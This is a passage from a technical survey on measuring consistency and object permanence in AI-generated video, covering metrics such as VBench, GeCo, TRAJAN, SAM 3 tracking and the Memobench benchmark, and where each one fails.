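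VBench computes embeddings from whole frames, so a change in a small object may barely affect them. A program can crop or mask each object and embed it separately, but it must then match each object's region in one frame to its region in the next.

VBench also measures whether movement is smooth. It drops every second frame, reconstructs the missing frames with an interpolation network that assumes motion is regular over a few frames, and compares them with the originals. Jerky movement should give a large difference.

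*DynaCue* (Chen, 2026) tested these measures by planting faults in 100 clips from the generator StepVideo. One fault froze the picture for 160 milliseconds, or four frames, and another skipped forward by 240 milliseconds. For each fault, Chen compared a group of untouched clips with a group in which each clip had a 75% chance of containing the fault, and repeated the comparison 200 times. In a separate experiment with synthetic clips, the groups differed only in that an object moved 1.3 times as far in one of them, which is not a fault. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each measure found a difference between the groups. A measure that couldn't detect the change would still find a difference about 5% of the time.

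| Measure | Freeze | Skip | Larger movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench subject consistency | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| VBench background consistency | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| VBench motion smoothness | 5.5 | 5.5 | 87.5 |
| Count of frozen episodes | 73.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Largest change in motion, relative to the clip's usual speed | 50.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |

The VBench measures did no better than chance on either fault, even with 20 clips in each group for the freeze and 40 for the skip. Motion smoothness mostly responded to the amount of movement, so a low score may only mean that the clip contains a lot of it.

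The last measure in the table did better on skips because it avoids averaging. It divides the clip into overlapping windows of eight frames, finds the window whose motion differs most from the clip's typical window, and divides that difference by the clip's usual speed. This makes a small skip easier to detect in a slow clip. Without the division, a similar test found the skip in only about a third of comparisons. Chen selected the last two measures partly for their results on these planted changes, so the results probably overstate how well they work. But the motion measure also worked on a change that Chen tested after the selection. When clips from another generator sped up for half a second and then slowed down, it detected the difference in 81.5% of comparisons, compared with 5.5% for motion smoothness.

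Results on human movement support the same conclusion. *HumanScore* (2026) ranked 13 generators on the anatomy and motion of the people in their videos. VBench's appearance scores, including subject consistency, had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.81 with HumanScore's anatomy scores but only 0.19 to 0.35 with its motion dynamics scores.

### Depth and camera geometry

In a rigid scene, the depth of each visible point and the camera's motion determine where that point should appear in the next frame. The reprojection error is the distance between that predicted position and the observed one. If a camera circles a chess set and a bishop bends, the bishop's reprojection error is large even if its colours match between frames. Warping error would miss this fault because it stays low for any movement that the optical flow can follow.

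*GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) is a detector built on this principle for static scenes with a moving camera. For each frame, it takes the other frames in a short window and uses pretrained networks to estimate the optical flow, the depth of every pixel and the position of the camera. It then computes two cues.

The motion cue is the difference between the observed flow and the flow that the camera's movement alone would produce:

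$$F_{\text{residual}} = F_{\text{flow}} - F_{\text{rigid}}$$

GeCo computes it only for points visible in both frames. The depth cue, which Gu and colleagues call structure consistency, also covers points where the flow has no match. GeCo moves the other frame's depth map to the current camera position and subtracts it from the current depth map to get the difference $\Delta z$.

The motion cue is in pixels and the depth cue is in units of distance, so GeCo converts both to ratios before combining them:

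$$m^2 = (\Delta u / f_x)^2 + (\Delta v / f_y)^2, \qquad s = |\Delta z| / D, \qquad M^2 = (c\,m)^2 + s^2$$

Here $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the horizontal and vertical parts of the residual flow, $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels, and $D$ is the depth of the point. The factor $c$ is 1 if the point is visible in both frames and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pillar passes in front of an empty table, and afterwards there is a vase on the table. Based on the earlier frame, the wall behind the table is at a depth of 4, while the vase is at 3. The flow has no match for the vase, so $c$ is 0, but $s$ is 1/3 and the vase shows up clearly in the error map.

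Gu and colleagues tested the cues on two sets of clips with planted faults. WarpBench has 200 clips of objects and rooms, with part of the picture bending smoothly in each. OccluBench has 30 clips (5,165 frames) in which an empty area is hidden behind something and contains a new object when it comes back into view. The table gives average precision, which is 100 if the error map ranks every faulty pixel above every normal one. MEt3R is an earlier method that aligns frames in 3D and compares their DINO features.

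| Error map | Bending objects | Bending in rooms | New object behind an occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion cue | 64.9 | 87.1 | 4.4 |
| Depth cue | 25.6 | 51.7 | 62.4 |
| Both cues | 60.6 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| MEt3R | 16.3 | 30.3 | 46.5 |

The motion cue was the best for detecting bending but nearly useless on OccluBench, because it excludes the places where a hidden object reappears. Many other measures that match points between frames also exclude those places, so a good score from them is not evidence about object permanence. It is unclear why adding the motion cue raised the result on OccluBench from 62.4 to 83.5 when it detected almost nothing there alone.

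In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced a single frame of each WarpBench clip with its bent version and had each method pick it out. The motion cue found the frame in 72% of the object clips and 89% of the room clips, while MEt3R found it in 7% and 15%. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 20 frames per clip, so MEt3R's feature comparison did little better than chance on subtle bending.

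GeCo's formula doesn't include colour, so if the gold part in the previous section's example turned black without moving, both cues would be near zero. OccluBench doesn't test this, since its planted objects always appear where there was empty space. GeCo also treats any independent movement as an error. This works when the prompt asks for a still scene, and GeCo correctly flagged globes that kept spinning in generated videos when the prompt called for no movement. But it would also flag pedestrians walking normally down a street.

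*Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (2026) uses only the static background, so that moving objects such as pedestrians don't cause false alarms. It estimates the camera's movement separately from several background regions. In a rigid scene the estimates should agree, so disagreement means that parts of the background are moving relative to each other. It then checks whether the depth of the background stays stable. The method does not check the moving objects themselves.

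GeCo can also steer a generator, because a program can calculate how each change to the video would affect its error. When Gu and colleagues used GeCo to steer CogVideoX-5B on 45 prompts, the combined error fell from 0.147 to 0.135, a modest gain on the measure being optimized. MEt3R barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.098, which Gu and colleagues take as further evidence that MEt3R is insensitive.

### Locating the jump in reprojection error

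A map for every frame still leaves someone to find the moment when the scene broke. Oh and Yun (2026), in *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, proposed a way to find it in June 2026 that needs no real video for comparison. They worked with generated videos of robot arms. Their tool is DROID-SLAM, a program that reconstructs the camera's path and the scene's depth from video and reports a reprojection error $e_t$ as it goes. The method ignores the first few frames while the program warms up, then picks the frame with the largest jump in error:

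$$t^* = \arg\max_t |e_t - e_{t-1}|$$

DROID-SLAM links that frame to several others. The method picks the link with the largest average error and draws the error at each pixel as a heatmap. In the examples from robot videos, the heatmap marked an arm that had lost its shape and another that had thickened.

The method worked less well outside robot videos. OpenAI's Sora clip of a woman walking down a Tokyo street has visible oddities, but they last throughout, so the error was high (1.93) but never jumped by more than 0.006. In a clip from xAI's Grok of a hand squeezing a jelly-like apple, the method found the right frame, but the heatmap spread across the picture. Oh and Yun also tested a recorded clip and a version that an AI model had edited, and the edited version had the lower error (0.14 against 0.19).

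When they replaced frames with corrupted images, the program could no longer match any points, the error sometimes dropped to zero, and the method always picked the wrong frame. An error of exactly zero should therefore count as a tracking failure. The formula also picks a frame from every video, even a faultless one, so without a threshold it can only rank moments for a person to check. There is little room for a threshold between the recorded clip's largest jump, 0.0039, and the Grok clip's, 0.0041.

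Oh and Yun also combined reprojection error with a flow-based measure to score whole videos, then tested whether low-scoring (more consistent) videos better predicted how often a real robot succeeds. The real success rate was 79.0%. An AI judge watching the generated videos estimated 74.6% from the most consistent third, 66.2% from a random set and 70.2% from the least consistent third. The benefit of the filter is uncertain because even the least consistent third gave an estimate closer to the real rate than the random set did.

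### Why a frozen video scores perfectly

A clip that repeats its first frame 81 times gets a perfect score on every consistency measure above. It has no warping error or flicker, each frame's embedding has a similarity of 1 to those of the first and previous frames, and depth and camera geometry never change.

Real generators come close enough to this for it to distort rankings. Huang and colleagues noticed that relatively still scenes can "cheat" their consistency scores. Their four generators ranked in exactly the opposite order on subject consistency and on the share of clips with substantial movement:

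| Generator | Subject consistency | Clips with movement |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.2% | 42.2% |
| LaVie | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| ModelScope | 89.9% | 66.4% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.2% | 89.7% |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in LTX-Video, an open generator that scored highest on three of their four general quality measures even though its videos had very little camera movement.

The first correction is to report movement next to consistency. VBench estimates optical flow, averages the largest 5% of movements so that small objects count, and classifies the clip as static if the result is below a threshold. Gu and colleagues use no threshold. They divide the average movement between frames by the picture's diagonal and add this up over the clip, so the total doesn't depend on resolution and depends little on frame rate. In their test of indoor scenes, LTX-Video had by far the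 lowest geometric error, 0.038, but its total movement was only 21% of the diagonal. Google's Veo 3.1 had an error of 0.196 with movement of 136%. These two errors are not comparable, because Veo showed far more of each room and so had more chances to make errors. Veo's advantage over OpenAI's Sora 2 is more convincing, because Veo had a lower error (0.196 against 0.226) with almost twice the movement.

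The second correction builds movement into the score. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, a benchmark for models that predict what a robot will see, weight their measure of smoothness by the amount of movement, so that still backgrounds don't inflate it. The same idea would work for subject consistency. A program could multiply the score $S$ by a factor that depends on the amount of movement $d$ and a chosen threshold $\tau$:

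$$S' = S \times \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\tau}\right)$$

A nearly frozen clip with a consistency of 0.98 and a quarter of the required movement scores 0.245, while a clip with enough movement and a consistency of 0.90 scores 0.90. Because the factor never exceeds 1, movement beyond the threshold does not raise the score.

Videos with several shots need a different correction, because a generator can repeat the same shot after every planned cut. *CaT-Movie* (2026) points out that such a video scores a perfect 1.0 on similarity between shots. Its evaluation therefore credits consistency across a planned cut only if the camera setup changes there. Under that rule, a video that repeats one shot scores at most 0.24.

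A fixed threshold for movement penalizes clips that should be still, such as a bowl of fruit on a table. PVBench instead compares the amount of movement with what the prompt calls for, which works only if the prompt is available.

Even then, the measure can pass a clip in which the wrong thing moves. If the camera pans across a street where every pedestrian has frozen mid-step, the whole picture moves and the total is high. GeCo would also miss the fault, because frozen pedestrians fit its assumption of a static scene. To detect it, a program has to follow each pedestrian from frame to frame and measure their motion relative to the street.

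## Following objects and points through a video

To detect that one pedestrian has frozen or disappeared, a program needs a separate track for each pedestrian, with a label that stays the same throughout the video. A mask track marks all of an object's pixels in each frame and shows whether the object is still there. Point tracks follow individual spots on a surface, such as a fingertip, and show whether the object's parts stay together. Most checks need both, because a mask can cover a hand accurately even as the hand grows extra fingers.

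### From words to masks

SAM 2, which the BrokenVideos annotators used, is the easiest tool for someone who already knows which object to check. The user clicks an object, and SAM 2 carries its mask forward by comparing each new frame with a memory of how the object looked before. It follows only what the user marked, so a sixth wolf pup that appears halfway through the clip never gets a track.

Its successor can start from words. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) of Meta describe it in *SAM 3*. Given a short noun phrase such as "wolf pup", SAM 3 repeats four steps for each frame:

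1. The tracker moves every existing mask to its new position.
2. The detector, which doesn't use earlier frames, marks every pup it can find.
3. The program pairs the two sets of masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers.
4. A detection without a partner starts a new track, and a track that goes too long without a matching detection drops out.

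From time to time, confident detections also replace the tracker's own masks, so that its memory doesn't consist only of its own predictions. Meta's updated version, *SAM 3.1*, tracks many objects jointly and runs about seven times faster with 128 objects, which helps in crowded scenes.

In SAM 3, the detector matters far more than the tracker. On one set of recorded videos, SAM 3 scored 58.0 on a measure that combines finding objects with keeping their identities apart, compared with 70.5 for people. Carion and colleagues then replaced the tracker with a simple program that links detections from frame to frame, and the score fell only to 55.7. It fell to 30.1 when they kept the tracker and used another detector.

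The choice of phrase therefore matters. If a user asks for "red scarf" and the scarf turns blue, the detector may stop finding it and step 4 then ends the track, so a change of identity would look like a disappearance. The phrase "scarf" is more likely to keep the track going through the change, and a later check can measure the colour.

A plain phrase also matches more objects. To pick the right one, *RGraph-Eval* (Lazarev, Zimina and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging generated robot videos, uses a multimodal language model to draw a box around the intended object in a few keyframes, which are frames chosen to represent a stretch of video. It then keeps the SAM 3 track that overlaps the box.

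### Following points

Point trackers differ mainly in how much information they use at once. *KLT*, a classical method, picks corners in the picture and follows each one from frame to frame with optical flow. *CoTracker3*, from Meta, follows many points jointly. According to *Weakly Supervised Fish Segmentation through Point-Supervised Tracking and Motion-Informed Language* (2026), CoTracker3 uses the history of each track and the relations between tracks to recover points that something has covered. *AllTracker* follows points densely across the picture.

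The standard score for such trackers is Average Jaccard. It starts from a distance threshold $\delta$ and sorts each prediction into three counts. A true positive (TP) is a visible point that the tracker places within $\delta$ of its true position. A false positive (FP) is a point that the tracker calls visible but places too far away, or that is really hidden. A false negative (FN) is a visible point that the tracker misplaces or calls hidden. Then

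$$\text{Jaccard}_\delta = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Average Jaccard is the mean of the Jaccard scores at thresholds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, after scaling the video to 256 by 256. Suppose a point is visible in ten frames, and the tracker places it within 1 pixel in 2 frames, 2 pixels in 4, 4 pixels in 6, 8 pixels in 8, and 16 pixels in all 10. A misplaced point counts as both a false positive and a false negative, so the first score is 2/(2+8+8), or 0.11. The other scores are 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1, and the average is 0.49. Papers usually multiply the average by 100.

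Aydemir, Güney and Xie (2026), in *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling*, compared trackers on recorded video, including their own Track-On-R. These are some of the Average Jaccard scores:

| Tracker | Robot videos (RoboTAP) | Action clips (Kinetics) | Varied clips (DAVIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootsTAPIR | 64.9 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| CoTracker3 | 66.4 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| AllTracker | 68.8 | 56.8 | 63.7 |
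| Track-On-R | 70.9 | 57.8 | 68.1 |

Track-On-R has the best scores, and its lead is larger on long first-person videos where objects are often hidden. On those videos it placed 67.3% of visible points correctly, averaged over the five thresholds, against 54.0% for CoTracker3. On short clips the differences are small enough that a tracker can be chosen for convenience. None of these tests used generated video.

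A user also has to decide where to put the points. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) used a regular 32 by 32 grid. On a 1280 by 720 video, that puts a point every 40 pixels across and every 22.5 down, so a face 80 pixels wide and 90 high gets about eight points. For small objects, it is better to scatter points inside the object's mask. The same paper started a new grid whenever more than 30% of the points on an object went out of sight. That is sensible for robots, but someone looking for faults should record the loss before replacing the points, because the disappearance may itself be a fault in the video.

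### Comparing identity along a track

A track means that the tracking program has labeled an object as the same one throughout. To test whether it is, a program can crop the object out of each frame, compute the crop's embedding and compare that with a reference from early in the clip.

For faces, the natural choice is a face-recognition network such as ArcFace, which is trained to give similar embeddings to different photographs of the same person. Its embeddings therefore change more when the person changes than when the expression does. Other objects need a general image network that is sensitive to identity, such as DINO, which VBench uses. Its scores will probably be noisier than those of a face network, since it wasn't trained to distinguish similar objects, such as two mugs. In both cases the program should blank out the background, or a change of scenery will lower the score.

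In *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation*, Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to tracking errors. Their tool, VIGIL, averages the tracker's internal features over the object's mask in each frame and takes the cosine similarity with the features of the original object. The reference never changes, so slow drift still lowers the score. They treat a low score only as evidence of an error, because ordinary changes in appearance also lower it.

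Suppose a generated clip shows a woman who talks to the camera, turns to a window and turns back. A face network might give these made-up scores:

| Second | View of the face | Similarity to second 0 | Similarity to the previous second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Front | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Front | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Side | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Side | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 6 | Front | 0.62 | 0.70 |
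| 7 | Front | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 8 | Front | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The lower score at second 4 is weak evidence that her identity changed, because a side view resembles the reference less than a front view does. The score is still low at second 6, when she faces the camera again, and that is stronger evidence. The last three seconds closely resemble each other, so the new face is stable. The label would be a change of identity that happens between seconds 3 and 6 and lasts to the end.

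The average similarity to second 0 is 0.765, which would not reveal any of this. The average would be the same for a woman who kept her own face but spent six of the eight seconds in profile, scoring 0.70 in those seconds and 0.96 in the other two. A program should compare frames with similar views, or keep several references. It should also set its cut-off using recorded clips of people who turn away and back, scored by the same network, because a score of 0.62 means different things in different networks.

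The scores in the table would look the same if a second woman stood at the window and the track jumped to her while the first had her face turned.

### TRAJAN: judging a clip by its motion

*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a clip by how its points move, whereas an embedding compares how things look. Its model, TRAJAN, was trained on the motion in 15 million recorded clips, and it reconstructs point tracks less accurately when a generated clip moves differently.

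TRAJAN starts with point tracks from BootsTAPIR, a tracker in the table above. An encoder compresses a sample of the tracks into a small 128 by 64 array, which has to summarize all the motion in the clip. A decoder then receives that array and the position, at one moment, of a point that the encoder never received. It has to produce that point's whole track, including the frames in which the point is hidden. TRAJAN can therefore succeed only if the motion of the held-out points follows from the motion of the others. This is true of a rigid car, where a few points determine the rest, but not of a hand whose fingers appear and dissolve.

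The clip's score is the Average Jaccard between the rebuilt tracks and the BootsTAPIR tracks. TRAJAN scored only 55.8 even on recorded clips from the same source as its training data, so a middling score is normal. The score also compares two models' tracks without using true positions, so it can fall if BootsTAPIR mistracks a glove that is blurred but otherwise correct.

To test whether the score matches what people notice, Allen and colleagues collected ratings from three people for each of a set of clips from older generators. They measured the rank correlation between the score and the ratings, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The comparison below is with warping error, from the previous section. EvalCrafter and VideoPhy are collections of generated clips.

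| Clips | Motion consistency: TRAJAN | Motion consistency: warping error | Appearance consistency: TRAJAN | Appearance consistency: warping error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCrafter, all | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| EvalCrafter, more camera movement | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| VideoPhy, all | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| VideoPhy, more camera movement | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

TRAJAN has a clear advantage only on the EvalCrafter clips with more camera movement. Across all EvalCrafter clips, it performs about as well as warping error, and when Allen and colleagues repeated the study with five raters and a simpler scale, warping error was slightly ahead on both kinds of consistency. Both measures correlate weakly with ratings of how realistically objects interact (0.19 and 0.09 for TRAJAN). The raters also disagreed a good deal, which limits how high any correlation can go.

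Part of the trouble is that people rate generated clips lower when they contain more movement. In ratings collected earlier for EvalCrafter, the amount of movement alone correlated at -0.58 with temporal consistency. That is nearly as strong as warping error at 0.61 and stronger than TRAJAN at 0.52. When Allen and colleagues compared only clips with similar, substantial amounts of movement, TRAJAN's correlation was 0.33 and warping error's fell to 0.08.

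TRAJAN is much better at ranking generators than clips. When its scores were averaged for each of 11 generators, they had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the realism ratings. The overall score is therefore useful for choosing a generator, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a single clip contains a fault.

The map of errors is more useful for that purpose. TRAJAN can compute Average Jaccard for each point over a short window of time rather than the whole clip. In one example, a glove changes shape through the early part of the video and then settles. The average over all points drops sharply during the change, showing when the fault occurs. Colouring each point by its own score in the frames around the lowest average shows that the badly rebuilt points lie on and immediately around the glove. A person still has to look at those frames to identify the type of fault.

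TRAJAN missed a beer glass that collapses into a table and disappears. Human raters marked the clip down on every question about consistency and realism, but TRAJAN and all the other automatic measures scored it highly because the glass moved smoothly and was easy to track. TRAJAN also treats hidden points as missing data, so its encoder does not distinguish a point whose object ceased to exist from one that went behind a pillar.

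### Did the object vanish, or did the tracker lose it?

If the track of a white cup ends at frame 60, in the middle of the picture, either the generator removed the cup or the tracker lost it, and you can't tell which from the track alone.

*PEDRA* (2025), a benchmark for generated pedestrians, counts a person as having disappeared if their last detected position is more than 10% of the frame's width from the left and right edges and more than 10% of its height from the top and bottom (128 and 72 pixels in a 1280 by 720 video). The rule is good for finding candidate disappearances, but it also flags people who walk behind a bus or whom the tracker loses.

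Tracking errors can look like faults in the video. Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *When Trackers Fail*, explain that one wrong mask enters the tracker's memory and influences every later frame, so a brief error can become permanent. SAM 3 sometimes switches to a look-alike when its target leaves and doesn't switch back. In a fault detector, that switch would register as a person teleporting and changing face. The tracker's confidence is unreliable because it can stay high after a switch. Rapid swings in confidence are a better warning, and the same group uses them to decide when to check a track.

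Five checks help to separate the two explanations:

1. *Look for an occluder.* A program can make the annotator's check for occlusion with another object's mask over the cup's last position and a depth estimate for that object. The psychologist James Gibson argued, as Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, recall, that human perception distinguishes being hidden from going out of existence. A long occlusion needs its own test, after the cup should have come back.

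2. *Ask a detector about the frames after the break.* It should search each frame afresh, with no track to continue. If it finds a cup at the old position, the tracker failed. SAM 3 has a separate output for whether the named thing is in the picture at all, but on still images its agreement with human labels was 0.82 on a scale where people reached 0.94 and chance is 0. Its detector and tracker also share an image encoder and may fail together, so a different model is a better witness. The tool from *When Trackers Fail* asks a multimodal language model to find the target before judging whether the tracker's box is right. VIGIL's model can also request an enlarged crop, since small objects lose their detail at low resolution.

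3. *Run a second tracker.* Aydemir and colleagues found that the errors of different point trackers are only weakly correlated, and that picking the best of six trackers at each frame would beat every one of them by a wide margin. The second tracker should work differently. *PointSt3R* (2025), for example, matches points between frames without using the frames in between, and comes within 2.9 points of CoTracker3 on DAVIS clips. If one tracker keeps hold of the cup, the cup is probably still there.

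4. *Track backwards.* Place points at the cup's last position in frame 61 and follow them back to frame 50. If they land on the cup, it was still there in frame 61 and the track broke by mistake. If they belong to the table behind it, they should go out of sight at frame 60, where the cup still stood in front. When something like the cup reappears later, tracking can start from there. VIGIL does a version of this by using its current memory of the target to mark the target in the first frame, then measuring the IoU with the correct mask.

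5. *Measure how often the same tracker fails on recorded clips.* Objects in a recorded clip don't cease to exist, so once cuts, exits and occlusions are ruled out, the remaining breaks are the tracker's own.

The last check shows how much to trust the others. Suppose 4 in 100 tracks break without explanation in recorded clips and 10 in 100 in generated ones. If the tracker fails equally often on both, about four of the ten breaks are its own errors, and a detector that reports every break is right about 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the detector reports a break only when a second tracker loses the object at the same moment. If the second tracker fails on 5 tracks in 100, independently of the first, both fail together on 0.2 tracks in 100, and the six real disappearances make up about 97% of the reports. If they fail together on one track in 100, the figure is about 86%.

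Trackers may not fail equally often on generated and recorded clips, because generated clips may have odd textures or movements that were absent from the trackers' training data. The recorded clips should therefore match the generated ones in subject, speed, resolution and compression. The paired real clips that Li and colleagues collected for Skyra would suit this. The weak correlation between trackers was measured with point trackers on recorded video, so anyone using mask trackers would have to measure it again.

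The two explanations can also both be true. If the cup melts into a shape that no longer looks like a cup, the tracker loses it because the generator failed. A detector may report nothing, but points tracked from inside the last good mask will often still land on what is left of the cup. The correct label is shape distortion, but a program that only checks whether the cup is present would record a disappearance.

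When the checks disagree, the sensible answer is "cannot tell", with the frames attached for a person to look at.

### The risk in filling gaps

Many tracking systems close gaps automatically. The one that Lazarev and colleagues built keeps every mask that SAM 3 finds and uses SAM 2.1 to fill only the frames where the chosen SAM 3 track has no mask. They tested it on 100 annotated videos of real robots handling objects, with ten frames from each:

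| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 from text, gaps filled | about 89.65 | 89.51 | 89.58 |
| SAM 3 from text, gaps left open | 89.41 | 72.86 | 80.29 |
| SAM 3 from boxes | 82.25 | 76.70 | 79.38 |
| SAM 2.1 from boxes | 90.54 | 84.02 | 87.16 |

(The precision in the first row follows from the recall and F1 that Lazarev and colleagues report.)

Filling the gaps raised recall from 72.86% to 89.51% without lowering precision, recovering about three fifths of the objects that SAM 3 alone had missed. A detector that reported every gap in the unfilled tracks as a disappearance would have raised many false alarms on videos in which nothing disappeared.

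The case for filling gaps is strong, but these figures come from recorded video, where almost any gap in a visible object's track is a tracker error. No object in the test ceases to exist, so the test cannot show what SAM 2.1 does when, for example, a cup vanishes from a generated video. SAM 2.1 might correctly return an empty mask, or it might mask a similar cup or the patch of table where the cup stood, which would hide the fault by leaving no gap in the track. RGraph-Eval's score counts which objects are visible, so it would then wrongly count the missing cup as present.

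The remedy is to keep the filled masks but record which program produced each one. To check a filled stretch, the program can compare the embedding of each filled region with that of the cup before the gap. If the similarity does not drop, the filling probably repaired a tracker error. If it drops at the first filled frame and the detector finds no cup there either, the track should end at the last mask that SAM 3 found, and the occluder check then determines whether the cup is hidden or gone.

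## Testing whether a hidden object comes back the same

While a cup is hidden behind a vase, frame-to-frame measures can't check it. Warping error masks out the covered area, there is no visible cup to crop for an embedding, and a point tracker can only estimate the cup's position. The only evidence is in the frames before the cup disappears and after it should have returned. The depth cue from Gu and colleagues can be applied to those frames, as it was on OccluBench, but it would miss a change in the cup's colour.

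Some objects should change while they are hidden. A cup should come back unchanged, but a burning candle should come back shorter, and a walking man should come back further down the street. A hidden object can therefore fail to return, come back as a different object, or come back in the wrong place or state. A test that checks for only one of these errors will miss the others.

### From infants to video generators

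The idea of object permanence comes from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget thought that infants acquire it gradually, by acting on objects around them. Later researchers found signs of it early in the first year by measuring where infants look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants watch an event that would be impossible if a hidden object still existed, and extra attention to the event suggests that they expected the object to be there. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported object permanence in five-month-olds in 1985.

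Researchers can test a video generator by having it produce what happens to a hidden object, whereas an infant can only react to an outcome. Two benchmarks from 2026 take this approach. Memobench turns the camera away from an object and back again, and WROP hides objects behind screens, in tunnels and under cups.

### Memobench and its reappearance score

Memobench, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, contains 360 reference clips. They rendered 196 in a game engine, where an observer turns away from a moving target and later faces it again. They filmed the other 164 indoors, with a camera that pans away from a process, such as salt dissolving, and then pans back. A generator receives the first frame, a text prompt, and the camera's path if it accepts one.

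In each reference clip, an annotator marked the frame where the target has completely left the picture and the frame where it is fully back. These two frames divide the clip into visible, disappeared and reappear phases. Chen and colleagues then scaled the phase times to the length of the generated clip. If the target is back 70% of the way through the reference clip, the reappear phase of an 81-frame generated clip starts at about frame 57. This assumes that the generator moved the camera on the same relative schedule as in the reference clip.

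The main measure is the Object Reappearance Score (ORS). SAM 3 searches every frame of the reappear phase for the target by its description, and the score is

$$\text{ORS} = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} p_i$$

where $n_R$ is the number of frames in the phase, $n_d$ is the number in which SAM 3 finds the target, and $p_i$ is its confidence in each of those. Suppose the phase has 25 frames, and SAM 3 finds a cup in 15 of them with a confidence of 0.8. The score is 12/25, or 0.48. A cup that SAM 3 finds in all 25 frames with a confidence of 0.48 gets the same score, so the number alone doesn't show whether the object was absent for part of the phase or merely hard to recognise.

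Chen and colleagues tested ten open models. The camera control score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the camera's rotation followed the reference. The last column is the percentage of yes/no memory questions that the clips passed.

| Generator | ORS | Camera control | Memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.582 | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| LingBot-World | 0.381 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| LTX-Video | 0.330 | 17.1 | 57.0 |
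| Wan2.2 | 0.328 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.294 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| FantasyWorld | 0.276 | 27.2 | 37.1 |
| HunyuanGameCraft | 0.266 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| CogVideoX | 0.251 | 12.0 | 42.7 |
| Open-Sora | 0.182 | 16.8 | 48.3 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 0.157 | 17.3 | 36.5 |

HunyuanWorldPlay did best and also followed the camera path most closely. LTX-Video came third on ORS and first on the memory questions, but these ranks are misleading because it barely moves the camera, so the target often never leaves the picture. Stable Virtual Camera failed in the opposite way on clips where the reference camera turns by 90 degrees or more. It followed the path very closely (92.4) but had an ORS of only 0.012. Its developers trained it on static scenes, and it cannot predict where a moving target has gone.

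### Why the score cannot tell one cup from another

SAM 3 finds whatever fits the phrase, so a search for "cup" keeps the ORS high even if a white cup goes behind a vase and a blue one comes out. A search for "white cup" would still accept a different white cup with a larger handle.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how little ORS depends on the original object. They gave a large version of Wan2.2 the text and camera path for 50 clips but withheld the first frame, so it never saw the target. It scored 0.53, against 0.21 for the same model with the first frame. It may have invented its own target and kept that consistent, or kept the target in view throughout, but it could not have brought back the original.

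An ORS is a reasonable test for missing objects but a poor one for objects whose identity has changed, which is a common failure. When Chen and colleagues sorted LingBot-World's failures on the filmed scenes, they counted 83 clips in which the object's identity drifted and 15 in which the object vanished. On the rendered scenes, the object vanished in 85 clips and its identity drifted in 49.

The score also depends on how the user words the search. On 30 clips, LingBot-World scored 0.462 with the original description of the target, 0.168 with "a photo of" in front of it, and 0.030 with only its first word. Chen and colleagues take the drop to 0.030 as evidence that the score reflects the object's meaning. But the drop to 0.168 suggests that much of the sensitivity is to wording, because "a photo of a cup" means nearly the same as "a cup". Scores from two generators are comparable only if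 the search phrases are identical.

Memobench measures identity separately, using DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, to compare patches of each returning frame with the first frame. The measure keeps only the 40% of patches that match best, so it can leave out a small object that has changed and score mostly unchanged background.

### The yes/no questions

Chen and colleagues use yes/no questions to find faults that the automatic measures miss. For each scene, a language model writes 24 questions, six each on following instructions, consistency of objects and background, memory, and physics. The good answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, so a judge's tendency to say yes doesn't inflate the scores. The researchers remove questions that the model answers wrongly on the reference video and questions that fail to penalize known bad clips, and people review the rest. Gemini 3.1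 Pro then answers the remaining questions about each generated clip.

In two worked examples, the filter removed the questions closest to object permanence. One of them asked whether the person reappeared in a place that fit their earlier path. The memory question that remained for that scene asked whether the walking animation was continuous.

Thirty people answered a sample of 96 questions, and their majority answers matched the judge model's 92.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. But they watched the reference videos, in which nothing goes wrong. The agreement therefore shows that the questions are clear, but gives little evidence of whether the judge notices a swapped cup in a generated clip.

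*World Observer* (2026) makes a related criticism of Memobench and similar benchmarks. A model judge can rate whether an object's return looks natural, but it can't verify where the object moved while out of view. Such models also track hidden objects poorly. According to *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), they scored near chance in two earlier benchmarks that tested whether they could follow a ball hidden under identical cups.

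### Comparing the object before and after

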